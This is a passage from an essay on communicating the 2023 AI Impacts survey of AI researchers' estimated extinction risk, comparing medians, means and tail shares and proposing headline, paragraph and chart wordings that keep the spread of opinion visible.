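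The nearest parallel to a threshold-share headline comes from research on how much agreement people perceive among climate scientists. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* reports an experiment in which people who had not seen the true level of agreement on human-caused climate change guessed 67 percent on average, about 30 points too low. Other participants guessed before and after reading the true level. Their estimates rose by 23 points on average, with 74 percent of them raising their estimate and 10 percent lowering it.

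Some of that change may come from people repeating the number they had just read. Even so, it suggests that plainly stating how many experts hold a view can quickly change what readers believe about expert opinion. A statement that 47 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent risk might do the same, but it is harder to interpret because it contains two percentages. A reader could think the other 53 percent see no risk, when many of them answered 5 percent.

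A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show separate groups the 5 percent median, the 16 percent mean, the 47 percent share or all three with the spread. They could then ask what the typical researcher answered, how many researchers expect extinction, how far researchers agree and what the reader now believes. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, the usual rule of thumb is:

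people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

An experiment with four groups would need about 1,600 people, 400 in each, to detect a modest difference of 0.2 standard deviations between groups. Hoes and Gilardi's smallest experiment was about twice that size.

### Wordings that keep the spread

Adamczewski recommends showing the range of opinion whenever anyone presents the ESPAI's results. Of his four changes to the earlier analysis, he is most confident about this one. He suggests describing the timing forecasts by stating the range of the middle half of respondents in words. For automation by 2048, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance, a quarter gave less than 1 percent, and another quarter gave more than 60 percent.

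He also offers shorter versions for writers with less space, but these leave out the disagreement among respondents. One is that surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely by 2048 and probable by 2103. This preserves the uncertainty of the combined forecast, but readers can't tell from it that a quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 above 60 percent. A good short version has to include the spread of answers, which is the first thing lost when a description is shortened.

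Adamczewski's advice covers only the timing questions. It carries over easily to the general extinction question, where a single sentence could read:

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Of these researchers, 47 percent answered 10 percent or more, and at least a quarter answered 19 percent or more.

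A headline that gives the median and then, after a semicolon, the upper tail leaves out the mean, the low response rate and the fact that the question had no deadline. It also gives no detail about the many answers near zero, and an editor who cuts it at the semicolon leaves only the median. A safer headline would be "Half of surveyed AI researchers put catastrophe risk at 5% or less, nearly half at 10% or more", because an editor can't easily cut one side of the disagreement. "Catastrophe" is vague, but it is better than "extinction" for a question that also covers disempowerment.

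A paragraph has room for the main qualifications:

In October 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no time limit. The median among the 1,321 people who answered this version was 5 percent, but 47 percent answered 10 percent or more, and at least a quarter answered 19 percent or more. These high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent. A separate group, asked about losing control of AI, gave a median of 10 percent. All these figures summarise personal judgements of the risk, and about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part in the survey.

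The paragraph still leaves out that most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. It also leaves out how much of the probability is for literal extinction and what efforts to prevent a catastrophe respondents had in mind. A reader who needs one probability for a decision gets both 5 and 16.2 percent, with no advice on which to use.

For a chart, a good design lines up all the answers from lowest to highest. The horizontal axis shows how far along the line a respondent is, and the vertical axis shows that person's answer from 0 to 100 percent. A description of the chart could read:

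The line shows, from lowest to highest, how likely 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 thought it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median, halfway across the chart, is 5 percent. The line reaches 10 percent shortly afterwards, because 47 percent of the researchers answered 10 percent or more. The shaded middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points.

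An advantage of this design is that it also shows the mean. Each respondent is drawn as a thin column whose height is their answer and whose width is an equal share of the axis, so the share of the frame under the line equals the mean. For the 2023 answers, that share is 16.2 percent, and most of the area is on the right, under the upper tail.

The scale of the vertical axis affects what people notice. On a linear scale, half of the answers lie in the lowest twentieth of the chart, and 0.1 percent looks the same as 1 percent. A logarithmic scale separates them, but it cannot show zero, and the area under the line no longer shows the mean. Shendruk's chart of the XPT forecasts uses a roughly logarithmic scale that includes zero and gives extra room to answers between 1 and 10 percent. This makes low answers easier to compare but makes 10 and 50 percent look closer than they are.

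A bar chart would be more familiar to most readers, but its bands need care. If one band includes both 5 and 10 percent, readers can't tell what share of respondents answered at least 10 percent. Starting one band at 5 percent and another at 10 avoids this problem.

The chart and its description leave out the other wordings of the question and the researchers who didn't reply. A smooth line also makes each answer look precise, even answers from people who had no idea and typed a round number.
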